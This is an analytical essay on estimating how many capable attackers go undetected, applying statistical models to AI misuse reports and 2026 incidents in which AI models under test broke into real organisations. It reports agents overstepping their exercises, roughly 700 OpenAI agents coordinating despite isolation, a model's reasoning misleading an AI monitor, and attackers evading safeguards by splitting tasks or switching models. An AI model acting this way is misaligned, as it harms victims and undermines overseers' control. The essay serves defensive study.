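# Estimating how many capable attackers go undetected

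## Why detected attackers are not a fair sample

Companies that run AI models employ security teams to look for people who misuse the models or break into the company's systems. Like security teams at banks, armies and software firms, they know how many attackers they caught but have to estimate how many they missed. The estimate matters most for capable attackers, meaning people, groups or AI systems that can carry out a serious attack and take steps to avoid discovery. A team may catch only a few of these in a year. Criminologists, ecologists and epidemiologists have worked on closely related problems for decades.

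Capable attackers make up the same share of detected attackers as of all attackers only if a team catches both capable and ordinary attackers equally well. Suppose a team detects 200 ordinary attackers and 2 capable ones in a year, so capable attackers are about 1% of those detected. If capable attackers hide better, the team misses a larger share of them, and 1% understates their share of all attackers by an amount that depends on how much better they hide.

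### A model of finding and missing

The usual way to write this down has two steps. First, attackers arrive. Sort them into classes (here ordinary and capable), let s stand for the class, and let λₛ be the average number of attackers of that class who turn up per year. T is the length of the period in years. Then the team finds some of them. The detection probability dₛ is the chance that the team finds a given attacker of class s within the period. The period has to be part of the definition, because an attacker the team misses this year may come to light next year. The average number found is the product of all three:

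μₛ = λₛ · dₛ · T

The actual number found will scatter around that average. If attackers arrive independently of one another and at a steady rate, the scatter follows the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of finding exactly n attackers when the average is μ:

P(n) = e^(−μ) · μⁿ / n!

If a team catches an average of two attackers a year, it has a 14% chance of catching none in a given year, a 27% chance of catching one, 27% for two, 18% for three, and 14% for four or more. It could therefore catch nobody one year and four people the next without any change in its methods or the attackers it faces.

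A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare shows that if you toss a coin independently for each arrival in a Poisson stream with rate λ, with probability q of heads, the heads form a Poisson stream with rate λq and the tails form another with rate λ(1 − q). The two streams are independent of each other. Here heads means that the team detects the attacker, so the attackers it catches and those it misses form two independent Poisson streams. If the team knew λ and d exactly, it would therefore learn nothing about how many capable attackers it had missed that year from catching two instead of none. Finds are informative because λ and d are uncertain, and the team can use Bayes' rule to revise its estimates of them.

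Real attackers break these assumptions to some degree. People who share a toolkit arrive in groups, and one new detection rule can expose a dozen of them at once. Both effects make the yearly counts vary more than the Poisson formula predicts.

Now suppose the team finds ordinary attackers with probability 0.8 and capable ones with probability 0.1. (The figures are invented.) Dividing each count by its detection probability gives 200 / 0.8 = 250 ordinary attackers and 2 / 0.1 = 20 capable ones. The capable share rises from 1% to 20 out of 270, or 7.4%. *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* (Cheng, Eck and Crawford, 2019) reviews this kind of estimate. Dividing is correct when the detection probability is known. When that probability differs between members of the population, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator adds up 1/d over everyone in the sample, where d is each member's detection probability,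 so each ordinary attacker the team caught counts as 1.25 attackers and each capable one as ten.

The team missed 50 ordinary attackers and 18 capable ones, so capable attackers make up 26% of the attackers it missed, compared with 1% of those it caught.

The estimate of 20 capable attackers is also imprecise because it rests on only two detections. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives 95% limits of 0.24 and 7.22 for the average when a single count is 2. Dividing those limits by the detection rate of 0.1 gives a range of about 2 to 72 capable attackers. With 250 ordinary attackers, the capable share could be anywhere between 1% and 22%. The same calculation gives about 217 to 287 ordinary attackers, which is narrow enough to plan with. The ranges for capable attackers also treat the 0.1 as certain, which no team can justify.

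### The same record from two attackers or two hundred

The counts depend only on the product of λ and d. The team detects two capable attackers on average if there are 2 and it always finds them, if there are 20 and it finds each 10% of the time, or if there are 200 and it finds each 1% of the time.

| Detection probability | Capable attackers in the year | Average number found | Capable share, alongside 250 ordinary attackers |
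|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2 | 2 | 0.8% |
| 0.50 | 4 | 2 | 1.6% |
| 0.10 | 20 | 2 | 7.4% |
| 0.01 | 200 | 2 | 44% |

The count alone gives no reason to favour one row over another. Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*, apply the same model to injuries and other health events, and point out that a true number equal to the reported number always fits the data. A team that reports its count as the total is assuming the top row is correct, usually without realising it.

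More data of the same kind does not help. Ecologists meet this problem when their records show where people saw a species but not where people looked and saw none. The logarithm of the expected count is a sum in which abundance contributes one constant and detection another. *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (2014) proves that such records, however many there are, determine only the total of the two constants, so they can show only where a species is more common and where it is less. Similarly, if a security team's detection of capable attackers has stayed constant, a lasting doubling in the number found means that the number present has doubled. But the team cannot compare the number of capable attackers with the number of ordinary ones, because d differs between the two groups.

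The pattern of counts over time also isn't enough to determine how many attackers go undetected. In disease surveillance, *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models* (2020) compares epidemic models with different reporting probabilities and finds that they can fit the same series of case counts practically equally well. An analyst has to use outside information to set the reporting probability or some other quantity in the model.

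Statisticians have tried to solve this by adding explanatory variables, some for how many events occur and some for how many people report. Brennan and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data in an easy setting, with one variable driving the events, a separate one driving the reporting, and 50 observations. They ran the simulation 5,000 times for each strength of effect. However strongly the second variable influenced reporting, the 95% range for its effect included zero, so an analyst could not tell whether it made reporting more or less likely. A security team would need more than four years to collect 50 monthly counts. In real applications, statisticians rely on outside knowledge instead. When Stoner and colleagues estimated tuberculosis in Brazil in 2019, they took the overall reporting rate from World Health Organization estimates and stressed that the result depended heavily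 on it.

If a team estimates d from how easily it caught the attackers in its own solved cases, the estimate will tend to be too high, because those cases over-represent attackers who were easy to find, even within a single class. Suppose that of the 20 capable attackers, ten are a little careless and have a detection probability of 0.19, while ten are very careful and have a detection probability of 0.01. The average is 0.1, so the team expects to find two, as before. On average, 1.9 of those two come from the careless ten. From these cases, the team would estimate d at about 0.18 and the population at about 11, when it is really 20.

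### Skill and footprint

The example used 0.1 on the assumption that capable attackers are harder to find. They may be, but d depends on both the attacker's skill and the attack's footprint, which is the volume and visibility of the traces it leaves.

Imagine that each action an attacker takes has a small chance q of drawing notice, independently of the others. After k actions the detection probability is

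d = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Let q be the chance that defenders detect any one action. A skilled intruder with q = 0.001 who uses software to carry out 3,000 actions has a 95% chance of being discovered, while a beginner with q = 0.02 who gives up after ten actions has an 18% chance. These figures assume that each detection is independent, which favors the defender, because a team that has no means of seeing a technique will miss it every time. Even so, the calculation shows that a more skilled attacker is not necessarily harder to catch.

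Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attacker of roughly this kind, a well-resourced and professionally run Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's AI model Claude against about 30 organisations. According to the report, Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second. The operators got past Claude's training by posing as employees of legitimate security firms, until "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". One case is not enough to estimate how often capable attackers get caught, but a group with the same skill and a tenth of the activity might never have come to Anthropic's attention.

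Data on ordinary crime come closer to a measurement. Lammers, Bernasco and Elffers (2012), in *How Long Do Offenders Escape Arrest?*, used the Dutch DNA database, which links crimes by the same person even when that person is unidentified. They studied 4,430 people who had left DNA at two or more crime scenes between 2002 and 2009. By the end, the police had not identified 2,294 of them. Each additional crime raised an offender's arrest rate by 19%, an effect of the larger footprint. Offenders whose crimes were all of different types had 2.84 times the arrest rate of those who stuck to a single type. Lammers and colleagues read this as a sign that specialists gain experience and learn to avoid risks. The seriousness of the crimes made no significant difference.

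Six increases of 19% multiply to 2.84, so in this model committing six more crimes cancels a pure specialist's entire advantage over a completely versatile offender. The comparison is rough because specialisation is an indirect measure of skill, and the police may put less effort into some types of crime. The data also exclude any burglar careful enough never to leave DNA.

Direct tests of whether less capable offenders are more likely to be caught have given conflicting results. Moffitt and Silva (1988), in *IQ and delinquency*, compared 13-year-old delinquents who had a police record with those who had none, and found no significant difference in IQ. Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz (2018), in *The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal*, used an American survey that follows people from adolescence into adulthood, and found that offenders with higher verbal intelligence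 were more likely to avoid arrest. The results may differ because the offences of 13-year-olds require too little planning for intelligence to matter much. Intelligence test scores are also a weak proxy for skill at avoiding detection.

Detected offenders can also differ greatly from undetected ones on one trait and only slightly on another. *Are Arrested and Non-Arrested Serial Offenders Different?* (Lammers, 2014) used the DNA records to compare how far apart offenders' crimes were. It found no large difference between offenders the police had arrested and those they had not, and concluded that arrest data are probably less selective than researchers had suspected. This is reassuring about geography, but it does not extend to the number or variety of crimes, where the same database had shown clear selection effects.

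With AI tools, the quality of an attack no longer tracks the skill of the person behind it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is running an operation. One French-speaking criminal in the report built a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys, but left the address of a staging server exposed. A Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer recognised it. Both were capable of serious harm, but only the Russian group took much trouble to hide. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common each kind of attacker is. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, found that the highest-risk accounts were not always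 the most prolific.

### The dark figure and where to look for it

Criminologists call the offences or offenders that never enter the records the dark figure. In the model, its average for each class is λₛ(1 − dₛ)T, which gave the 18 missed capable attackers. Biderman and Reiss (1967), in *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime*, argued that the main question about any new way of exploring the dark figure is which offences the method tends to reveal, rather than how many. A victim survey, for instance, picks up crimes that the police never heard of but misses crimes that the victims never noticed.

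Every method of estimating the dark figure needs information about d from outside the count. The most direct way to get it is for defenders to launch test attacks on their own systems, as the US military has done, because they know how many attacks there were and can count how many anyone noticed. Sometimes the attacker's records survive, as they do when an AI model under test breaks into outside systems, and investigators can check which victims knew they had been attacked.

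Repeat observations can also help estimate detection rates. When residents report problems to a city agency, the first report establishes that a problem exists, and *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses the duplicates that follow to estimate how fast people report. Repeat arrests can serve the same purpose for offenders, though some offenders are much easier to catch than others, which complicates the estimate. Separate lists of the same population help too. If a charity's list contains a fifth of the names on a police list, it probably covers about a fifth of the population, as long as being on one list does not change the chance of being on the other.

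Changes in how hard people look can also reveal what was missed earlier. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, and the frauds that came to light under them give some idea of what earlier scrutiny had missed. Similarly, a search of stored records can uncover intrusions that nobody saw at the time, along with their dwell time, the interval between the start of an intrusion and its discovery. Anonymous surveys of athletes can estimate doping without catching anyone, but only if the athletes answer truthfully.

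## Accounts banned by AI companies: what the records show and leave out

Companies that run AI models can log what users ask the models to do. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on the sources that defenders rely on, ranks these logs as the clearest and most detailed evidence of how attackers use AI. But the companies' published records cover only the users they caught. The study by Guru and colleagues is a useful example because they explain how they chose their cases. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

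### How an attacker gets into the data

To be one of the 832, an attacker first has to use Claude. Anthropic's automated safeguards or threat intelligence analysts then have to flag the account, and someone has to investigate it. Anthropic has to conclude that the user broke its rules and ban the account. The account must also contain enough detail for Guru and colleagues to match the user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. They state that they chose the 832 for this detail from the accounts Anthropic banned that year. They do not give the total number of banned accounts, so an outsider cannot correct even for this last selection.

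The chance that a given attacker appears in the study is a product:

P(in the study) = P(uses Claude) × P(flagged) × P(investigated) × P(banned) × P(enough detail)

Each factor is the chance that someone who has passed all the earlier steps also passes that one. The factors are multiplied together, so a small disadvantage at each step becomes a large one overall. If a capable attacker is 80% (an invented figure) as likely as an ordinary one to pass each of the five steps, the capable attacker is only 0.8⁵, or 33%, as likely to end up in the study.

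Care does seem to help attackers avoid being flagged. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spying tools. The safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into harmless-looking pieces across smaller sessions. In its cases on biological research, Anthropic treats open malice as evidence that a user is not very sophisticated, since a sophisticated user would make the requests look innocent.

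The investigation step may favour the defender, because analysts have limited time and would sensibly spend it on the worst cases. If a capable attacker is half as likely as a less capable one to be flagged, but twice as likely to be investigated once flagged, both are equally likely to be investigated overall. The evidence must then justify a ban, which is hard when each request is mundane. Anthropic makes this point about a Russian buyer who used Claude to get round European trade controls through price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches. Even a skilled attacker leaves little to classify if he gives Claude one narrow job. Nobody can tell from the 832 accounts how these effects balance out.

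Outside tips offer a small check on the flagging step. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine influence operations, meaning covert attempts to sway public opinion, and explains how the company found each one. Anthropic learned of two from outsiders. Researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner reported an operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI passed on a lead about one in Kenya. The cases are hand-picked, so two out of nine doesn't measure how often Anthropic's own flagging misses an operation. If Anthropic knew how many of the other seven the outsiders had also spotted, it could treat its own finds and theirs as overlapping lists and estimate how many operations both had missed.

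### What the risk score measures

Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100, called ARiES, which adds up the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. Risk formulas in security usually multiply their terms, so a zero in any term makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added theirs instead to keep cases with a missing piece, such as a novice who stumbles into building a working self-spreading exploit with no evident intent, or a criminal who has written malware but has no known victim yet. As a result, the score ranks cases by how much they should worry a defender but does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

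The scores have two limitations for estimating missed attackers. They draw partly on Anthropic's own safety classifiers, so some of the tools that help find an account also help score it. They also don't measure how well the user hid from Anthropic. In 84.4% of the accounts, the user had Claude help with "defense evasion", but in ATT&CK that means getting past the victim's security, so someone can write stealthy malware from an account that Anthropic can easily spot. A high score is therefore only a partial guide to who is a capable attacker, because part of being capable is taking steps to avoid discovery.

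The study's most surprising result is that technical sophistication was only weakly correlated with the rest of a user's score. The study removed sophistication from the score before comparing the two, to avoid correlating it with itself. The correlation was r = 0.28, so sophistication accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques did no better, at r = 0.27. Lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a victim's network, was a stronger marker. Only 54 of the 832 users had Claude help with it, and they averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all users.

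An analyst sorting through banned accounts should not assume that the most technically impressive user is the most dangerous. But the correlation between skill and harm in these accounts is weaker evidence about attackers in general. Unskilled people who do little harm seldom attract an investigation, and skilled people who do great harm quietly may never lose their accounts. Including both groups would strengthen the correlation, so leaving them out makes skill look less relevant than it is.

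### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change in what attackers do with AI, though they say improved detection "may have contributed". A shift in techniques supports their main explanation: finding accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while developing tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%.

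Better detection alone could explain the whole rise. There were about 0.50 medium-or-higher-risk accounts for every low-risk one in the first half, and about 1.28 in the second. If Anthropic became about 2.5 times better at catching riskier accounts while its detection of low-risk ones stayed the same, that would produce these figures without any change among attackers. In that case, the first half's record missed about 60% of the riskier accounts that the later methods would have caught. An improvement of that size in six months is large but not absurd for a young team working on a new kind of abuse. The shift in techniques doesn't settle whether attackers changed, because a classifier that gets better at spotting data theft will find more of it.

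The same problem will affect the next such study. According to the paper, Anthropic has already retuned its classifiers towards the techniques that go with high scores, which should raise the high-risk share among future bans even if attackers change nothing. Separating the effect of retuning from a real change in attackers requires a change in scrutiny unrelated to the attackers, like the one that followed Arthur Andersen's collapse.

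### How Anthropic found GTG-1002

The account with the highest possible score, 100, belonged to GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the Chinese state-sponsored group whose espionage campaign the previous section described. Anthropic noticed the group in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them. It confirmed break-ins at a handful of the group's roughly 30 targets.

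The group gave itself away by persisting, but most of what it did would not have stood out. Its software split each attack into small technical tasks for separate copies of Claude, and each task looked legitimate on its own. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that honest security testers use every day. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques in its activity, compared with a median of 16 for all accounts, but dozens of medium-risk users had comparable profiles and several low-risk users had used more than 30.

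An equally skilled group that attacked fewer targets or worked more slowly could have been much harder to detect. Suppose the group sent 50,000 requests and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being noticed (both numbers are made up). Anthropic would then have a more than 99% chance of finding the group, by the footprint formula in the previous section. If the group attacked three organisations instead of thirty, with as many requests for each, the chance would drop to 39%, and with one organisation it would drop to 15%. If detection depends on the rate of requests rather than the total, the group could also make itself harder to find by spreading its attacks on all thirty over a year.

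Being patient would have taken the group more time but not much more labour. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. At that rate, one operator could work through targets one after another and look from outside like a busy security tester with a client. The stolen passwords and the hidden user account that Claude created in a victim's database would still be in the logs, and an analyst who read them would probably see what was going on, but there might be nothing to prompt anyone to read them.

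Other attackers carelessly revealed information about themselves or their operations. In the September 2026 report, Anthropic describes Iranian propagandists who used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and foreign phone numbers to get round its block on Iran, then repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their jobs were. In a Chinese operation that compiled files on religious leaders, one user disclosed being an information security officer for the state. The French-speaking criminal who exposed his staging server had also exposed the access tokens for several of his messaging bots. Slips like these mostly helped Anthropic identify who was behind accounts it was already examining. They still skew the record, because the operations that Anthropic can describe and attribute in full are disproportionately those of people who revealed too much.

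### Counting accounts or counting actors

All the figures so far depend on what counts as one attacker. The definition affects the count most in distillation, the practice of training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. This is legitimate when the stronger model's owner agrees. Anthropic has accused seven Chinese AI developers of doing it covertly on a large scale, through fake accounts. Anthropic gives enough detail about four of them to work out how heavily each account was used.

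| Developer, according to Anthropic | Accounts | Requests | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 273 | over 3 million in 10 days | about 1,100 |
| Alibaba (at its peak) | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million a day | about 850 |
| Xiaomi | over 1,500 | over 400,000 in 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | almost 300,000 in 10 days | about 6 |

A Moonshot account's six requests a day are no more than an ordinary customer might send, so a team that judged accounts one at a time by volume would have little chance of noticing it. Anthropic instead looks for signs that accounts belong to the same reseller network and tries to trace the whole network to one organisation.

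The Alibaba campaign shows how counting accounts can overstate the number of attackers. Its operators used a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and when Anthropic banned those, they quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. Counting each account as an attacker would suggest that Anthropic had caught thousands and then faced a new wave, when in fact it had found one attacker and not removed it. The Poisson model in the previous section assumes that attackers arrive independently, so it should treat both pools as a single arrival.

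One person can do the same thing on a smaller scale. A man in Bangladesh ran a fake-news business through 29 Claude accounts. The footprint formula applies to accounts as well as actions. If a team has a 5% chance of noticing each of the 29 accounts, independently, it has a 77% chance of noticing at least one. So extra accounts can make an actor easier to find, as long as each does enough to risk discovery by itself. But finding one account removes the actor only if investigators can trace the other 28.

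Sometimes many people use a single account. Anthropic investigated one that had drafted a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, and found that it was a relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the rows of the table may overlap.

Guru and colleagues refer to both 832 accounts and 832 actors, but they score GTG-1002, which had several accounts, as a single actor. If other groups also had several accounts each, the study covers fewer than 832 attackers, and a few groups with many accounts could have changed the share of risky accounts from one half of the year to the other.

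OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a campaign that began no later than the first week of July and tried to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) gives the size of the campaign as over 15,000 accounts in one line and more than 15,000 users in another, although one user can hold many accounts. The number of actors depends on attribution, which is uncertain. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

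### What no provider can see

The company knows least about the first factor in the product, whether an attacker uses its model at all. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained network, and run it on private computers where no provider keeps a log. In Mali, a consultant had Claude write most of the software for a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant and acknowledges that the ban did not affect the system. If he had also used a local model to write the software, Anthropic would have had no record of him.

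Attackers also divide their work between companies. A network of fake dating apps used Claude for conversation, a small model from another provider to suggest replies, and a third model for pictures. Any single conversation looked like it came from an ordinary companion app. Other attackers do work that a provider can see, but under someone else's name. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign using stolen API keys (the credentials that let a program use a model) and mixed his requests in with those of the rightful owners.

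OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives the best measure of how little a provider may see. The company banned a single ChatGPT account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 this user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards, and ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other reports the user asked it to edit described 300 operators in one province, equivalent teams elsewhere, thousands of fake social media accounts, and trials of the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

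OpenAI could not confirm all of this, but it found memes and hashtags online that matched the reports. Almost nobody had viewed most of them. One banned account therefore represented an organisation of at least several hundred people, and OpenAI learned of it only because the user wanted help editing his reports. If he had edited them himself, OpenAI would have detected one fewer account and known of hundreds fewer operators.

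In a similar later case, OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had banned accounts belonging to a Russian operation in Latin America. It rated the operation's reach as Category 5 on a six-category scale, the highest of any operation it has disrupted. Yet the operation left only a modest trace in ChatGPT. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them making campaign material. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what their front organisation published was original research by local staff who did not know they were working for Russians.

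Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on misuse of Gemini, Google's own model, and on break-ins investigated for victims by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, so it can include attackers who never used Gemini. In May 2026 Google announced that it had identified, for the first time, an attacker with a zero-day exploit (one for a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about) that it believes was developed with AI. It added that finding the exploit early may have prevented a large-scale attack. The group's later *From Prompting to Autonomy*, listed on Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page, also covers attackers' use of other companies' tools. Evidence from victims leaves out break-ins that the victim did not notice or seek help with, but these gaps are different from those in a model's logs.

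### Do the most capable attackers have to use monitored models?

There is reason to hope that private models matter less for the attackers who matter most. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models on their own computers, so attackers who want to use those models have to do so where the companies can watch them.

Several cases fit this. GTG-1002, a state-backed group, chose Claude. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have good models of their own but, according to Anthropic, still went to great trouble to reach Claude. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and unsuccessfully tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of users, probably in China, who used ChatGPT to write propaganda about American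 AI, although the wider Chinese strategy favours local models. OpenAI says it does not know why they chose ChatGPT.

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* accepts the argument but names three conditions under which attackers would still leave monitored models: if open-weight models offered similar value for money, if safeguards on the monitored models became too strict to work around, or if most attacks did not need the best model.

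Two cases already support the second condition. When Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, the safeguards got in the way and the company gave up. Anthropic then saw Zhipu employees switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. The developer of a platform that resold model access to virologists built a mechanism to send sensitive requests to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. These users wanted the strongest model that would do what they asked, even if a stronger one was available. Strict safeguards therefore reduce detection somewhat, because the more reliably a company refuses capable attackers, the fewer of them will stay where it can see them.

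The third condition also looks at least partly met. GTG-1002 worked mostly with publicly available tools, and Anthropic says that none of the hacking operations in its September 2026 report relied on a technique new to defenders. An attacker who is satisfied with what Claude could do in September 2025 doesn't need today's best model and can use an open-weight model that has reached that level.

The evidence that capable attackers use monitored models is also biased, because it comes from the companies that do the monitoring. These companies can list the capable attackers who came to them, but those who went elsewhere appear in their records only by accident, as with the Takaichi campaign. The cases therefore prove that some capable attackers use monitored models, but a security team can't use them to determine whether the share is nine in ten or one in ten.

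Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved the company's strongest models, Fable and the more restricted Mythos models. Anthropic points to the safeguards that limit what these models will do for a hacker. That may well be the reason, but the record would look the same if capable attackers had used other models instead, or if a few had used these carefully enough that nobody noticed.

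## Intrusions by AI models under test in 2026: checking victims against the attacker's own records

An attacker's own records cover every victim, including those who never noticed the intrusion, but defenders rarely see these records. They did in 2026 because the attackers were AI models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing.

AI companies test models' hacking ability with exercises and keep a transcript of each run, which includes the model's commands and much of its reasoning. In a few runs, the model reached the internet and broke into real organisations. Investigators could count the break-ins from the transcripts, ask each victim whether it had noticed, and divide the number of break-ins noticed by the total. This gives the detection probability d directly, at least for the victims' own defences.

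### Anthropic's search of its transcripts

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began checking whether Claude had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet ended in a break-in. Four of the six hit the same company, so there were three victims. The earliest attacks dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercises, had known about any of them.

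Six runs in 141,006 is about 4 per 100,000. The four runs against one company repeated a single exercise, so it is safer to count three incidents, or about 2 per 100,000, with 95% Poisson limits of roughly 0.4 and 6. The rate depends heavily on the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran two exercises in late July with open internet access and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts, according to its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026). All 19 actions failed, so they add no victims who could have noticed a break-in.

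Anthropic notified its three victims on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not detected anything. Later in the same post, Anthropic writes that "the affected organizations had not detected the activity" and that it had since reached out to all three. The third organization may not have replied, so it is a little less certain that it had detected nothing.

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that one of these transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, most of them unrelated to the original exercises. A first pass picked out 9.2 million for closer review, and Claude read those.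 The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The final count is seven runs and four incidents. Anthropic has notified the fourth victim but does not say whether the victim had already noticed the break-in.

The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful check, but four is a small sample. If every success rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, finding four out of four implies a 95% probability that the search catches at least 55% of such incidents. The test is also weaker because Anthropic knew what those four incidents looked like when it designed the search.

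A less obvious risk of relying on an attacker's log is that it includes the attacker's own version of events. In the worst of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. One of Anthropic's AI monitors later flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in that transcript. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left just the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

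### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's case was far bigger. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that it involved about 700 agents, which are copies of a model that each work through a task on their own using software tools. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but coordinated through an improvised message board. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

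Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says it detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production servers early on Saturday 11 July, so the dwell time was between two and five days. According to SecurityBrief UK, Hugging Face uses language models to sort through its security data, and it spotted the break-in by correlating several signals. It is unclear whether detection ended the attack, because many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July and METR could not establish why.

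OpenAI had more information and took longer to understand it. Its technical report of August 2026 allows a fairly exact timeline:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert about agents scanning the research network. Staff trace it to a hacking exercise, and the on-call team advises that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage. Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal server, and rebuild it. |
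| 7 July | The exercises resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who did it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
| 19 July | A third alert at OpenAI leads to a wider investigation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies match their evidence. |

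Whether OpenAI "detected" its models depends on how detection is defined. An alert went off two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not connect its models with the victim until a week after the attack ended. A security team that estimates d from its own history has to choose one definition and use it consistently. If it counts every attack that set off an alarm, including alarms that staff dismissed and that therefore protected nobody, d will look high.

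The agents also got into accounts on four other services, as The Decoder and Forlini report. OpenAI describes two of these: a user's account at a file storage company that it calls Organization 1, and an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to anyone. The agents used both as staging posts from 9 July. OpenAI found the storage account during its own investigation, and Hugging Face's investigation had also found it. In a statement to Reuters on 28 July, which Willison reproduces, Modal's chief technology officer said that the company knew about the open application, but he did not say when it had found out. OpenAI does not say whether any of the four services or account holders noticed before someone told them.

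### Estimating the victims' detection probability

Together the two companies' incidents give nine victims, if each of the four accounts counts as one.

| Victim | Attacker | Noticed before anyone told it? |
|---|---|---|
| Company that shared a name with a fictional target | Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | No |
| Security company whose malware scanner leaked its credentials | Claude Mythos 5 | No |
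| Company with a poorly secured web application | An internal Anthropic research model | No |
| Unnamed third party, in January | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Not stated |
| Hugging Face | About 700 OpenAI agents | Yes |
| Holders of four accounts on other services | OpenAI agents | Not stated |

Suppose that, before seeing any of this evidence, every value of d from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. If k out of n victims noticed, Bayes' rule then gives a beta distribution, the standard curve for uncertainty about a probability, with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. Its average is (k + 1) / (n + 2). Of the four victims with a known answer, one noticed. Each of the other five may or may not have noticed.

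| Assumption | Noticed | Average estimate of d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the four known answers | 1 of 4 | 33% | 5% to 72% |
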